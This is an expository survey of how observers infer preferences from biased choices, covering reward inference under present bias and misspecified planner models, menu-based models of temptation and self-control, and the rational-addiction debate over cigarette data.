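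Suppose this person gives up something worth 1 today for a health benefit in a year. The benefit must be worth at least 74 to them. The observer has to conclude that it is worth more than 10¹⁵ or dismiss the choice as a mistake.

Fitting γ to the distant outcome doesn't help. A γ of 0.988 gives the right weight at one year, but it makes $110 tomorrow worth $108.70 today, which wrongly implies that the person would wait. Fitting γ to the one-day choice produces a large error at one year because the observer extrapolates from one day to 365. At a week, that fit gives a weight of 0.51, while the true weight is 0.42. An observer who sees only choices a few days apart might not notice the error.

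### Biased planners who reveal more

To measure such errors, a researcher has to know what the person values, which is rarely possible with real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with known reward functions. They began with a planner that always finds the best policy and altered one part of its calculation at a time. Some of these planners chose noisily, were too optimistic, misjudged their control over chance events, weighed gains and losses unequally or cared mostly about the best moment of an experience. Three others had biases about time. One had a low γ, one looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, and one discounted hyperbolically.

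The study's hyperbolic planner differs from the one described in earlier sections. At each step it divides a future value V by 1 + kV, so a single reward R that is t steps away is worth R/(1 + kRt). The reciprocal of that value is 1/R + kt. Each step of waiting adds the same k to the reciprocal for every reward, so the ranking of two rewards never changes as they get closer. Of the study's three planners, therefore, only the short-horizon one can reverse its preferences. The study also doesn't distinguish naive from sophisticated planners.

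In the main experiment, the observer started with 64 equally likely reward functions, watched up to 30 steps and updated by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. An observer who is certain of the truth scores 0, and one who learns nothing scores log 64 ≈ 4.2. The loss has no upper limit for an observer who becomes confident in a false reward function.

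When the observer knew exactly how the person planned, every bias except the unequal weighing of gains and losses led to better inference than perfect planning did, at least at some strength of the bias. This is because a perfect planner often behaves the same way under many reward functions. In one small grid, a perfect planner walks around a hole to reach a distant reward of 4, whether a closer reward is worth 0 or 1. A planner who looks five steps ahead goes for the closer reward if it is worth 1, so the observer can tell that it is worth something.

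Noise can help for the same reason, as Chan and colleagues prove. If one option is worth θ and the other nothing, a perfect planner always takes the first when θ is positive, however large or small it is. Under Boltzmann choice, a person takes the first option more often when θ is larger, so with enough data the observer can infer θ from how often they take it.

They also simulated a driver merging between two slower cars, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The last column of the table converts the average log loss back into a probability.

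| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing observed) | 1.39 | 25% |
| 7 | 1.38 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 50% |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, but among those who looked three or five steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. Such differences help reveal what drivers value, but more short-sightedness isn't always more informative. Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. Someone who considers only the next step reveals nothing about what they want later.

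### Treating a bias as noise

An observer benefits from a person's bias only if the observer models it. The person in the earlier example looks two steps ahead and takes a reward of 3 at step 1 over a later one at step 4. Suppose the later reward is worth 10, but the observer thinks it equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. An observer who assumes full planning without discounting, with α = 1, gives the person a probability of 0.0009 of taking the 3 if the later reward is worth 10, and 0.73 if it is worth 2. After seeing this one choice, the observer gives the true value of 10 a probability of only 0.1%, and the log loss rises from 0.7 to 6.7. An observer with the correct model would have learned nothing from the choice and stayed at 50%.

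Chan and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Treating every simulated person as a Boltzmann chooser made the observer's inferences worse by much more than they varied from one correctly modelled bias to another. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. So did an observer who mistook a short horizon for a low γ, or the reverse. But Chan and colleagues note that the observer needs a precise model to gain the extra information that a bias can provide. The study has no human data, so it can't show how closely a practical model would match a real person.

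### A discount factor that is nearly right

Simulations can show that a rough model of the planner is often good enough, but not that it always is. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved which errors in the planner model are harmless for every possible reward function, given unlimited data.

An observer who only wants to find the best policy can use the Boltzmann model with almost any pattern of noise, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. To rank all policies correctly, the observer needs a model that is right about everything except the value of α.

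Present bias can violate even the weaker condition, as when the naive gym member usually goes home although exercising is best without discounting.

The guarantees also fail if the observer correctly assumes exponential discounting but uses the wrong γ, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a similar ranking of policies isn't guaranteed, however close the assumed γ is to the true one. In 2022, they had presumed that a close γ would lead to a similar ranking.

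Suppose that joining a course has a reward of −900 and brings a benefit of 1,001 one step later. A person with γ = 0.90 values the course at −900 + 900.9 = 0.9, so they lean towards joining. An observer who knows about the −900 but assumes a γ of 0.91 infers a benefit of 990, because −900 + 0.91 × 990 is also 0.9. This observer predicts the person's decision correctly. But if the observer later corrects γ to 0.90 and keeps the inferred rewards, they will value the course at −900 + 891 = −9 and advise the person not to join.

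The inferred benefit is off by only about 1%, but the advice reverses because a large cost and a large benefit almost cancel out. The 2024 proof measures the distance between two reward functions by how they rank policies, from 0 (the same order) to 1 (the opposite order). It shows that no wrong γ guarantees a distance below 0.5. The proof requires only that some reward functions behave badly, so they may be rare. The difficulty disappears, for example, if the observer knows that only one step in the whole problem carries a reward, because γ then doesn't affect which policy is best.

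A related theorem concerns small errors in the observed choice probabilities, whatever their cause. Suppose a café customer values tea 0.01 more than coffee. With α = 1, they order tea 50.25% of the time, so a small error in that figure could make coffee look better. Getting the wrong drink would hardly matter to the customer, but the mistake is a complete reversal on Skalse and Abate's scale, because the scale adjusts reward functions to the same size before comparing them.

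Their 2024 paper left open whether a result like the one about γ holds for hyperbolic discounting. Their later theorems, described in the previous section, show that observers can make similar errors when discounting is non-exponential.

### When a better model helps

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. They measure the planner model's error by comparing its choice probabilities with the person's, and the inferred reward's error by the squared difference between its parameters and the true ones. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can cause a reward error more than half the largest possible.

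For any set of recorded actions, the proof constructs a hypothetical person who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward function they strongly favour a tiny range around each recorded action. The ranges are so small that the model is almost correct overall, but they contain all of the observer's data. Hong and colleagues think real biases are unlikely to match the data so precisely.

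Their positive result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strictly concave function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. It therefore has at most one peak. As the value of chocolate ice cream rises, for example, someone who has switched from vanilla to chocolate can't switch back. Averaged over possible sets of data, the result is then

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

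The divergence measures how much more probable the person's choices are under the true model than under the assumed one, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over those choices. A better model therefore lowers the upper limit on the error, but may not lower the error itself.

Some present-biased people don't meet the condition. The sophisticated planner in the section on task graphs accepts a task for a reward of 9, refuses it for 10 and accepts it for 11. Unless the planner's choices are very noisy, the probability of accepting falls and then rises as the reward grows, which the condition rules out. Hong and colleagues also give an example in which a nearly optimal planner violates the condition.

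For short-sightedness, which they model as a γ that is too low, they show that the divergence is at most

2nR|γ′ − γ| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ))

where n is the number of actions, R the largest possible reward, γ the person's discount factor and γ′ the assumed one. The limit shrinks to zero as γ′ approaches γ, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 4 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 667. By comparison, a model that gave everything the person did a probability of one in a million would have a divergence of at most 14.

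In their simulations, the errors were much milder than this limit suggests. On three grids, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a closer place worth 1. As the researchers lowered the person's γ, the person increasingly preferred the closer place. The observer assumed the original γ and had to infer the value of the goal. Small differences in behaviour led to small errors in that value.

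Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a game in which they steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then tested planner models ranging from nearly optimal play to an exact copy of this program. The closer the model was to the copy, the more accurate the inference. But the players' main mistake was misjudging gravity, so the experiment provides no evidence about impatience or changes of mind.

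The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume that a single one fits the data best, and in their experiments only one number is unknown. They also measure error differently. If the observer thinks the café customer values coffee 0.01 more than tea, when the reverse is true, the squared difference is only 0.0004, but the ranking is wrong. An approximate planner model is therefore probably good enough for an observer who already knows most of what a person values, but it may not be for one who has to infer every reward from behaviour.

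### People who overlook things or are still learning

A planner model can also be wrong about something other than time. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulate drivers who plan well but leave some objects out of their plans. On a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, the driver first chooses which objects to consider. This choice balances the benefit of a better plan against the effort of keeping more objects in mind, and also reflects habits such as ignoring ice. The driver then follows the best plan for a scene containing only the chosen objects.

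Suppose a driver takes a route over ice that saves 2 points but brings a 20% chance of hitting a parked car. An observer who assumes that the driver has seen the ice must conclude that the driver's penalty for a crash is less than 10 points, when it is actually 100. Yet the same driver may steer carefully around a parked car directly ahead, which implies a much higher penalty. Modelling the driver as noisier or more impatient would not explain why they are careless only near ice. Banerjee and colleagues report evidence that standard IRL is not guaranteed to recover this kind of behaviour.

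Their own method infers the habits from the driving but assumes the rewards are known. They tested it on 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 recorded drives each. It recovered a habit of ignoring cones more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars, because a driver usually has to consider parked cars to plan well, whatever their habits. They also applied the method to simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded on real roads.

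An observer who doesn't know which limitations a chooser has could estimate several at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this for language models rather than people. Its model combines preferences with a constant discount factor, a limit on planning, noise, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and occasional random choices. But each added mechanism can give the observer another way to explain the same behaviour.

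Most planner models also assume the person already knows what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. The paper first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always acting in the best way, shrinks towards zero. The observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming the learner's latest action is the best one. But the observer can't in general learn how much better the best action is than the alternatives. Someone who settles on thrillers might like comedies almost as much or not at all, and could behave identically in both cases.

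If the learner instead approaches Boltzmann choice, how often they take each action shows how much they value it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then estimate the values themselves, as long as a convention fixes the sum of the values.

These proofs assume no discounting, and they don't cover someone who never improves. The person with the endless chore always plans to start tomorrow and loses 10 units of benefit every day. Their average loss never shrinks, so they aren't a no-regret learner. An observer who assumed their latest action was the best one would conclude that they should keep waiting.

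## What choices between menus reveal about temptation and self-control

Someone who eats salad every day may enjoy it, or may struggle each time to resist a burger. Their lunch record looks the same either way, but their choice of restaurant may differ. If they would pay extra to eat somewhere that doesn't serve burgers, the burger affects them even though they never order it. Economists use the word "menu" for any set of options a person can choose from later, whether a restaurant, a savings plan, a contract or something else limits those options.

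### What a menu is worth

For someone who knows what they will want and has no trouble choosing it, a menu is worth as much as its best option. In 1979, David Kreps considered people who don't yet know what they will want. Suppose soup is worth 6 on a cold day and 2 on a warm one, salad is worth the reverse, and cold and warm days are equally likely. Before the weather is known, a café that serves only one of the dishes is worth 4, and a café that serves both is worth 6. In Kreps's theory, an extra option can raise the value of a menu but never lower it.

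In standard choice theory, a menu is as good as its best option, so adding options never makes it worse. Temptation breaks this rule. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) replaced it with a condition called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. For someone who prefers a salad-only menu to a burger-only menu, adding burgers to the salads can therefore make the menu worse, but not worse than the burger-only menu.

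The other three axioms come from the standard theory of choice under risk. First, the person can rank all menus consistently. Second, tiny changes in the options don't cause jumps in the ranking. Third, if the person prefers menu A to menu B, they also prefer A mixed with a third menu to B mixed with that menu in the same proportions. This last axiom also requires that the person doesn't care whether chance events happen before or after they choose.

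Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when there are two functions, u and v, that give the value of every menu as

value of menu = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any option on the menu. The function u gives the value of an option when the person is committed to it and nothing else is available. The function v measures how tempting the option is. The person chooses the x with the highest u + v, a compromise between the two. The last term is the pull of the most tempting option, whether or not the person chooses it. If they choose x, the menu is therefore worth u(x) minus a cost of self-control, which is the v of the most tempting option minus v(x).

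Suppose u(salad) = 5, u(burger) = 2 and v(salad) = 0. If v(burger) = 2, then u + v is 5 for the salad and 4 for the burger, so the person eats the salad. The menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3, because resisting the burger reduces the menu's value by 2. If v(burger) = 4, then u + v is 6 for the burger, so the person eats it. The menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as a menu with only the burger.

| v(burger) | Value of salad only | Value of both | Value of burger only | Lunch when both are available |
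|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Salad |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Salad, at a self-control cost of 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Burger |

An observer who sees only what people choose for lunch learns about u + v. The observer would conclude that the person with v(burger) = 4 prefers burgers, although this person would give up 3 to have the burger taken off the menu. The observer couldn't tell the other two people apart.

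The amount someone would pay for commitment doesn't measure how weak-willed they are. If u(salad) were 8 and v(burger) 4, the person would always eat the salad, but resisting the burger would lower their utility by 4. They would pay more to keep the burger off the menu than the person who gives in to it.

Menu choices also show how strong a temptation is, as long as the person resists it. When v(burger) = 2, adding the burger lowers the menu's value by 2. When the person gives in, the value falls by 3, which shows only that v(burger) is at least 3.

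Gul and Pesendorfer get around this with lotteries. Suppose cake has a u of 1 and a v of 5, so the person can't resist it. Suppose also that a burger has a v of 2, and that a menu of salad and the burger is worth 3. Now replace the burger with a ticket that gives a burger 90% of the time and cake 10% of the time. The ticket's v is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, which the person can resist, and the menu's value falls by 0.3 to 2.7. Dividing 0.3 by 10% gives 3, the amount by which cake is more tempting than a burger. In this way, choices between menus can determine u and v on a common scale for anyone who resists at least some temptations.

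### Resisting, giving in and changing one's mind

In Strotz's account, and in the β and δ model, the person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime. A sophisticated planner of this kind pays to remove the burger only if they expect to eat it. If they expected to eat the salad, the burger would make no difference to them.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. The person knows in the morning that the burger will be tempting, and avoids menus that include it because resisting is unpleasant. Strotz's planner is the limiting case in which resisting is so unpleasant that the person never does it. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) adds that in finite settings this approach covers all the behaviour that time-inconsistent models produce, and also allows for self-control.

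The two accounts differ on who benefits when the burger is taken off the menu. In Strotz's account, the morning self gains and the lunchtime self loses, while in Gul and Pesendorfer's there is only one person, who is better off. But when someone always gives in to temptation, both accounts predict the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell from the person's choices which is right.

Menu values of 5, 3 and 2 don't prove that a person expects to resist, either. Suppose someone has a 2/3 chance of an irresistible craving that makes them eat the burger, and a 1/3 chance of feeling no temptation. They never use self-control, but they value the full menu at (1/3) × 5 + (2/3) × 2 = 3. Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman proved in 2012 that every ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits some pattern of random indulgence. To tell the two explanations apart, an observer needs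 to know what the person expects to do at lunch, or what they actually do.

### Temptations that vary

Set betweenness rules out some ordinary reactions to temptation. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) describe a dieter who wants to eat broccoli but doesn't know whether they will crave something sweet or something salty. In their numerical version, the dieter easily resists the snack they don't crave but always gives in to the one they do crave. A menu with only broccoli is worth 3, adding either chocolate cake or crisps lowers its value to 1.5, and adding both lowers it to 0. This violates set betweenness, which requires that a menu combining two others not be worse than both.

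Uncertainty can also make a second temptation welcome. Suppose the dieter has an even chance of craving chocolate. If ice cream is already on the menu, they may want low-fat frozen yogurt there too, as a less harmful way to give in. In the paper's example, a menu of broccoli and ice cream is worth 3, and adding yogurt raises this to 4. (The paper gives 5, a slip that doesn't affect the ranking.) Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can't represent this preference for a dieter who would also like broccoli added to a menu of yogurt. In their model, such a dieter would always choose broccoli over yogurt, so the yogurt could only add to the temptation.

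Dekel and colleagues therefore average over several forms that temptation might take, each with its own probability and its own loss of utility from self-control. They keep u fixed, so the dieter is never unsure what is best. Allowing for that uncertainty too would cause severe identification problems. For example, if some extra dishes added 2 to a menu's value through flexibility and subtracted 2 through temptation, the person would seem indifferent to them.

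### Whether people choose menus with a cool head

All these models assume that people feel no temptation when they choose a menu. Jawwad Noor questioned this, since a menu that includes a burger may itself be tempting. Someone who picks a restaurant at noon, already hungry, may choose the one with burgers, and an observer would then see no wish for commitment. Noor's solution was to look at choices made long in advance, when temptation has less influence. This works only if distance weakens temptation without changing the choice in other ways. If people also see distant options less clearly, as Gabaix and Laibson assume, their early choices will be less well informed.

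People may also misjudge how tempted they will be. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, detect such errors by comparing people's choice of menu with their later choice from it. Suppose someone would rather commit to salad than to a burger. If they are glad when a burger restaurant adds salad to its menu, they must expect to eat the salad. Under a definition that Noor introduced, a sophisticated person is glad of the addition if and only if they will eat the salad. A naive person is also glad whenever they will eat it, but may be glad even when they won't.

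Ahn and colleagues describe this by adding a function v̂ for the temptation the person expects. Suppose v̂(burger) = 2 but v(burger) = 4. In the morning, the person values the full menu at 3 and expects to eat the salad, but at lunch they eat the burger. They would have paid at most 2 to remove the burger from the menu, although its presence leaves them 3 worse off. With v̂(burger) = 0, they would have paid nothing. A low willingness to pay can therefore mean either a weak temptation or a poor forecast of it.

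In 2018, the same three economists and Yves Le Yaouanq had proposed a simpler test, which compared the value of a menu with the value of what the person chose from it. A sophisticated person would value the two equally, and a naive person would value the menu at least as much as the choice. But someone who resists a burger with v = 2 values the menu at 3 and the salad at 5, so they would count as neither, even though they foresee everything correctly.

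The newer definition handles this case, but it assumes that people choose predictably. Ahn and colleagues argue that no definition of naivety can deal satisfactorily with both self-control and random choice. This is a difficulty for preference inference, which nearly always assumes that choices are partly random.

### Two systems in one person

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 dual-self model divides a person into a patient planner and a doer who cares only about immediate rewards. The planner can change what the doer wants, but doing so lowers utility. Unlike the successive selves in the β and δ model, both exist in every period.

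*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) extended this idea to problems with many steps and used it for inference. Its planner model has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2, each with its own reward function (r₁ and r₂) and discount factor. The person maximizes system 2's rewards minus a cost of self-control, equal to ψ times the reward that system 1 forgoes.

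In his example, a donut has a reward of 1 for system 1 and −1 for system 2, and a kale smoothie has rewards of 0 and 1. Eating the donut now is worth −1 and drinking the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ, so the person chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. For a single choice like this, the model is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula with u = r₂ and v = ψr₁. If the person orders today for tomorrow, with discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit on ψ rises to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

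Choosing a menu also causes conflict in this model, as one would expect from Noor's objection. Suppose the person can pay today to have kale available tomorrow, and would then choose it over the donut. System 1 would do better if the kale weren't there, so even paying for it takes self-control.

Peysakhovich simulated such people, with ψ = 5, on a grid with one donut and one smoothie. Someone who starts in the corner detours around the donut to reach the smoothie, but someone who starts close to the donut eats it. He generated 50 slightly noisy walks from every starting square and gave the inference algorithms the correct discount factors.

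Standard IRL inferred that the person liked donuts, because a single reward function can explain the short walks to the donut only if it gives donuts a positive reward. An assistant that relied on this result would offer the person a donut rather than nothing, which would leave them worse off by system 2's rewards. The adapted algorithm infers a separate reward function for each system. When its planner model matched the planner that had produced the walks, it correctly inferred that donuts had a positive reward only for system 1.

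Inference was less reliable when the planner model was slightly wrong. In one version of the model, system 1's values take account of the self-control that the person will use later, and in the other they don't. An algorithm that assumed the first version still ranked the rewards correctly when the walks came from the second. An algorithm that assumed the second version made the same mistake as standard IRL when the walks came from the first.

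We can tell the two reward functions apart only because system 1 discounts more steeply, so the donut's appeal fades with distance faster than its harm. If both systems had the same discount factor, the person would behave exactly like an ordinary planner with the single reward function r₂ + ψr₁. Peysakhovich assumes that system 2's rewards are the person's real goals, but we can't confirm this from the walks.

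### A story that few people read

In everyday life, people who avoid a temptation never show whether they would have resisted it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, solved this problem by sometimes giving people a menu they didn't want. Her 120 subjects in New York each wrote down a strange event from their own lives, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story in each session. The subjects then watched a four-digit number that changed every second, usually for 45 minutes. They had to report the number at five random moments, for $2 each. Anyone who read the winning story gave up the pay for one of the five reports.

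Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Half of the time they got the free choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, they were more likely to get the menus they had ranked higher.

| Ranking | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| No access, then free choice, then certain access | 36% |
| No access, then the other two equally | 2.5% |
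| Free choice above both of the others | 34% |
| No access and free choice equally, then certain access | 9% |
| No access, then certain access, then free choice | 7% |

(The remaining 12% ranked the menus in other ways.)

The pattern in the first row matches menu values of 5, 3 and 2. Only three people ranked the menus like a sophisticated present-biased planner who expects to give in. In the initial ranking, people could report a strict preference without penalty even if they were indifferent, so Toussaert also asked how much money they would give up, or how much extra work they would do, for a better-ranked menu. When she counted only people who would do either, the first group fell from 36% to 23%. Its members would pay an average of 14 cents to avoid the free choice, but those who were more curious about the story would pay more, as we would expect if the story tempted them.

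Random indulgence doesn't explain these rankings. Toussaert asked subjects how likely they were to read the story. She also paid them for correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would do, since paying them to predict their own behaviour might have changed it. Almost all subjects with these rankings expected to resist, and only one of those who got the free choice read the story, compared with over 20% of the other subjects who got it.

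Subjects also did worse at the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting it took some effort. If so, an observer who counts only cigarettes smoked will underestimate the benefits of a smoking ban, because the ban may also make life easier for people who have already quit.

The experiment gives less support to the exact form of Gul and Pesendorfer's model. At least 41% of the initial rankings violated set betweenness, mostly because people wanted to keep their options open. Few people expected to give in, but perhaps only because the temptation was easy to resist. The proportions might be very different with cigarettes.

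### Gym members who signed up to exercise less

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. Someone who only wanted the money had no reason to accept a condition, yet 64% of members chose the contract requiring 8 visits, 49% the one requiring 12, and 32% the one requiring 16. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract came 3.5 more times.

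But the researchers also offered members $80 to come fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. This is hard to see as self-control. According to a later summary by Carrera and colleagues, about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. They found no sign that people had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention. They argue that many people misjudge what a conditional payment is worth to them, and so tend to accept both kinds of condition.

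Carrera and colleagues also measured the wish for self-control by asking members what they would pay for a small bonus per visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they would pay more, they value the extra visits that the bonus would cause. On average, members valued each additional visit at between $1.78 and $3.00, so they wanted help going more often. But people who wanted more help by this measure were no more likely to accept the contracts. Information about how often members overestimate their attendance made people more willing to pay for behaviour change and less willing to accept the contracts.

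A rough calculation shows why self-knowledge might lead people to turn down the contracts. At these values, 3.5 more visits are worth between $6 and $11, so making an $80 payment depend on them is worthwhile only for someone with less than about a 13% chance of missing the target. Members had an estimated average β of 0.55 and β̂ of 0.84, so many were likely to overrate their chances. Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who took the contracts lost between $8 and $19 each on average, depending on the target. Some missed the target and lost the money, while others put off their visits and then crammed too many into the last days. A simple subsidy per visit would have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

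### What a wish for commitment proves

In a field experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose a great deal, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they had chosen were too low to keep them to the plan. Their wish to commit was evidence of a self-control problem, but the terms they chose were a poor guide to how severe it was.

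People may also commit themselves for reasons unrelated to an expected failure of willpower. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, subjects could remove an easy or quick option before choosing whether to work or wait for a larger reward. A desire to increase their motivation explained the results better than an expectation that their willpower would fail.

An observer who sees someone buy a commitment should therefore be slow to infer present bias. The buyer may expect to give in to a temptation, may expect to resist it with effort, or may have misunderstood the terms. In the gym study, accepting a contract was largely unrelated to estimates of β, so a Bayesian observer who saw someone accept one would barely change their estimate of that person's β. Refusing a commitment is also weak evidence against present bias, because a naive person sees no need for one and a sophisticated person may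 fear the penalty.

The clinic's binding smoke-free day, which separated the two smokers at the start, would be better evidence if the observer could rule out errors. One way is to make the opposite offer as well, for example by letting the smoker choose between a payment with no conditions and the same payment made only if they smoke that day. If the smoker accepts the smoke-free day but turns down the condition to smoke, a general taste for conditions becomes a less likely explanation. The observer would still have to ask what the smoker would do without the commitment, and sometimes leave them free to smoke, to learn whether they expect to give in or to resist with effort.

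## Rival explanations of addictive consumption

Observers usually have only a record of what smokers bought and at what price, and economists have drawn opposite conclusions from such records. Suppose someone buys a pack a day for years, then cuts down when the government announces that the cigarette tax will rise. One explanation is that the smoker plans well and thinks cigarettes are worth the risk. Another is that the smoker wants to quit but keeps giving in. A third is that many of the purchases were mistakes that reflect no preference.

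### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions usually result from consistent planning. In their model, a person's utility depends on how much of the addictive good they use now, c, and on a stock S that sums up their past use. In its simplest form, with a share d of the stock wearing off each period,

change in S = c − d × S

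Someone who smokes 200 packs a year with d = 0.5 ends up with a stock of 400, at which point the 200 packs added each year replace the 200 that wear off. If they quit, the stock falls to 200 after a year and 100 after two.

For a harmful good, a larger stock of past consumption lowers utility, so the same number of cigarettes leaves the person less satisfied (tolerance). But a larger stock also raises the value of one more cigarette, so a heavy smoker can be worse off than a non-smoker and still gain more from the next cigarette.

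A consistent planner takes the future harm into account as part of the price of smoking. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. This happens when

(ρ + 2d) × m > g

where ρ is the person's discount rate, m is how much a larger stock raises the value of another unit, and g is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. With d = 0.3 and m = g = 1, someone with a ρ of 0.05 is not potentially addicted, because the left side is 0.65. Someone with a ρ of 0.5 is, because it is 1.1.

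If the addiction is strong enough, there is a threshold stock below which use dwindles to nothing and above which it climbs to a high level. This would explain why few people smoke just a little. A period of stress can also push someone over the threshold permanently, so two people with the same utility function, income and prices can end up with very different habits. An observer who ignored the stock would wrongly infer that they had different values.

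Critics object that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because of events that make them unhappy, such as a divorce, and that they would be even unhappier without the addictive good. The addict in their model has no internal conflict, and so has no reason to pay to have cigarettes taken away.

### Testing the theory on cigarettes

If smoking next year makes smoking this year more worthwhile, an expected price rise should reduce smoking before it happens. A simple version of the model shows how large the effect should be. Let the stock be last year's smoking, and let this year's utility from smoking be

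a·c(t) − (b/2)·c(t)² + m·c(t)·c(t−1) − h·c(t−1) − p(t)·c(t)

where a is the appeal of smoking, b is how quickly that appeal wears off with each extra pack, h is the harm from last year's smoking and p is the price. A consistent planner smokes until one more pack adds nothing to this year's utility and next year's discounted utility combined. Rearranging that condition gives the equation that economists estimate:

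c(t) = constant + θ·c(t−1) + γθ·c(t+1) − p(t)/b, with θ = m/b

Suppose θ = 0.4, γ = 0.9 and a permanent price rise would eventually reduce smoking by 10 packs a year. If the price rises immediately, smoking falls by 5.2 packs in the first year. If the government announces the rise a year ahead, smoking falls by 2.2 packs in the year before it takes effect. A person who has the same habit but ignores the future (γ = 0) doesn't respond until the price changes.

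Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this with cigarette sales in US states from 1955 to 1985. Because something unobserved might affect smoking in both this year and the next, they compared this year's smoking with only the part of next year's that prices explain. Higher future prices went with lower sales now, as the theory predicts. The response to price was almost twice as large in the long run as in the short run.

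However, when Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same method to milk, eggs and oranges in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, all three appeared to be rationally addictive.

One reason is that consumption of many goods changes slowly. Suppose nobody has a milk habit, but each year's departure from average consumption is 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random change. The best estimate of one year's consumption from the years before and after it then gives each a weight of about 0.5. An analyst who read these weights as θ and γθ would conclude that milk was highly addictive and that milk drinkers were very patient. Using prices is supposed to prevent this error, but in Auld and Grootendorst's simulations, false results were still likely if even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They conclude that data on consumption over time often cannot distinguish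 rational addiction from ordinary persistence.

*Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) identified further problems with the cigarette study. Smokers could seldom have known about price rises a year ahead, since states had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes that early. States where smoking was already declining may also have raised prices more, which would make smokers appear to anticipate the rises. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend, higher taxes next year were associated with more smoking this year, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

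They therefore designed a better test, using the months between when a tax rise was enacted and when it took effect. They measured smoking from birth records from 1989 to 1996, which list how much each mother smoked. An announced tax rise large enough to raise prices by 10% reduced the mothers' smoking by about 1.8% before it took effect. Cigarette sales rose over the same months because people stocked up. In California, which had announced a tax increase from 10 to 35 cents a pack for January 1989, sales rose from 6.7 packs per person in November to 8.7 in December, then fell back to around 6. Someone with only the sales records would have seen people buying more cigarettes while some of them were probably smoking less.

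Mothers might also have become less willing to admit to smoking once a tax was in the news. But reported smoking fell more when the tax rise was larger, and an announcement by itself made no detectable difference. This doesn't fully rule out a change in reporting, since larger taxes may attract more anti-smoking publicity. These results are still much better evidence of foresight than the earlier test, at least for new mothers.

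### Foresight without consistency

Smokers who plan ahead may still be unable to keep to their plans. Gruber and Köszegi combined Becker and Murphy's stock with the β and δ weights and found that present-biased smokers also respond to expected prices if smoking is addictive enough. If they expect a future price rise to make them smoke less, they have less reason to keep up the habit now.

In the simple model above, a naive present-biased smoker follows nearly the same equation:

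c(t) = (a − βγh)/b + θ·c(t−1) + βγθ·(planned c(t+1)) − p(t)/b

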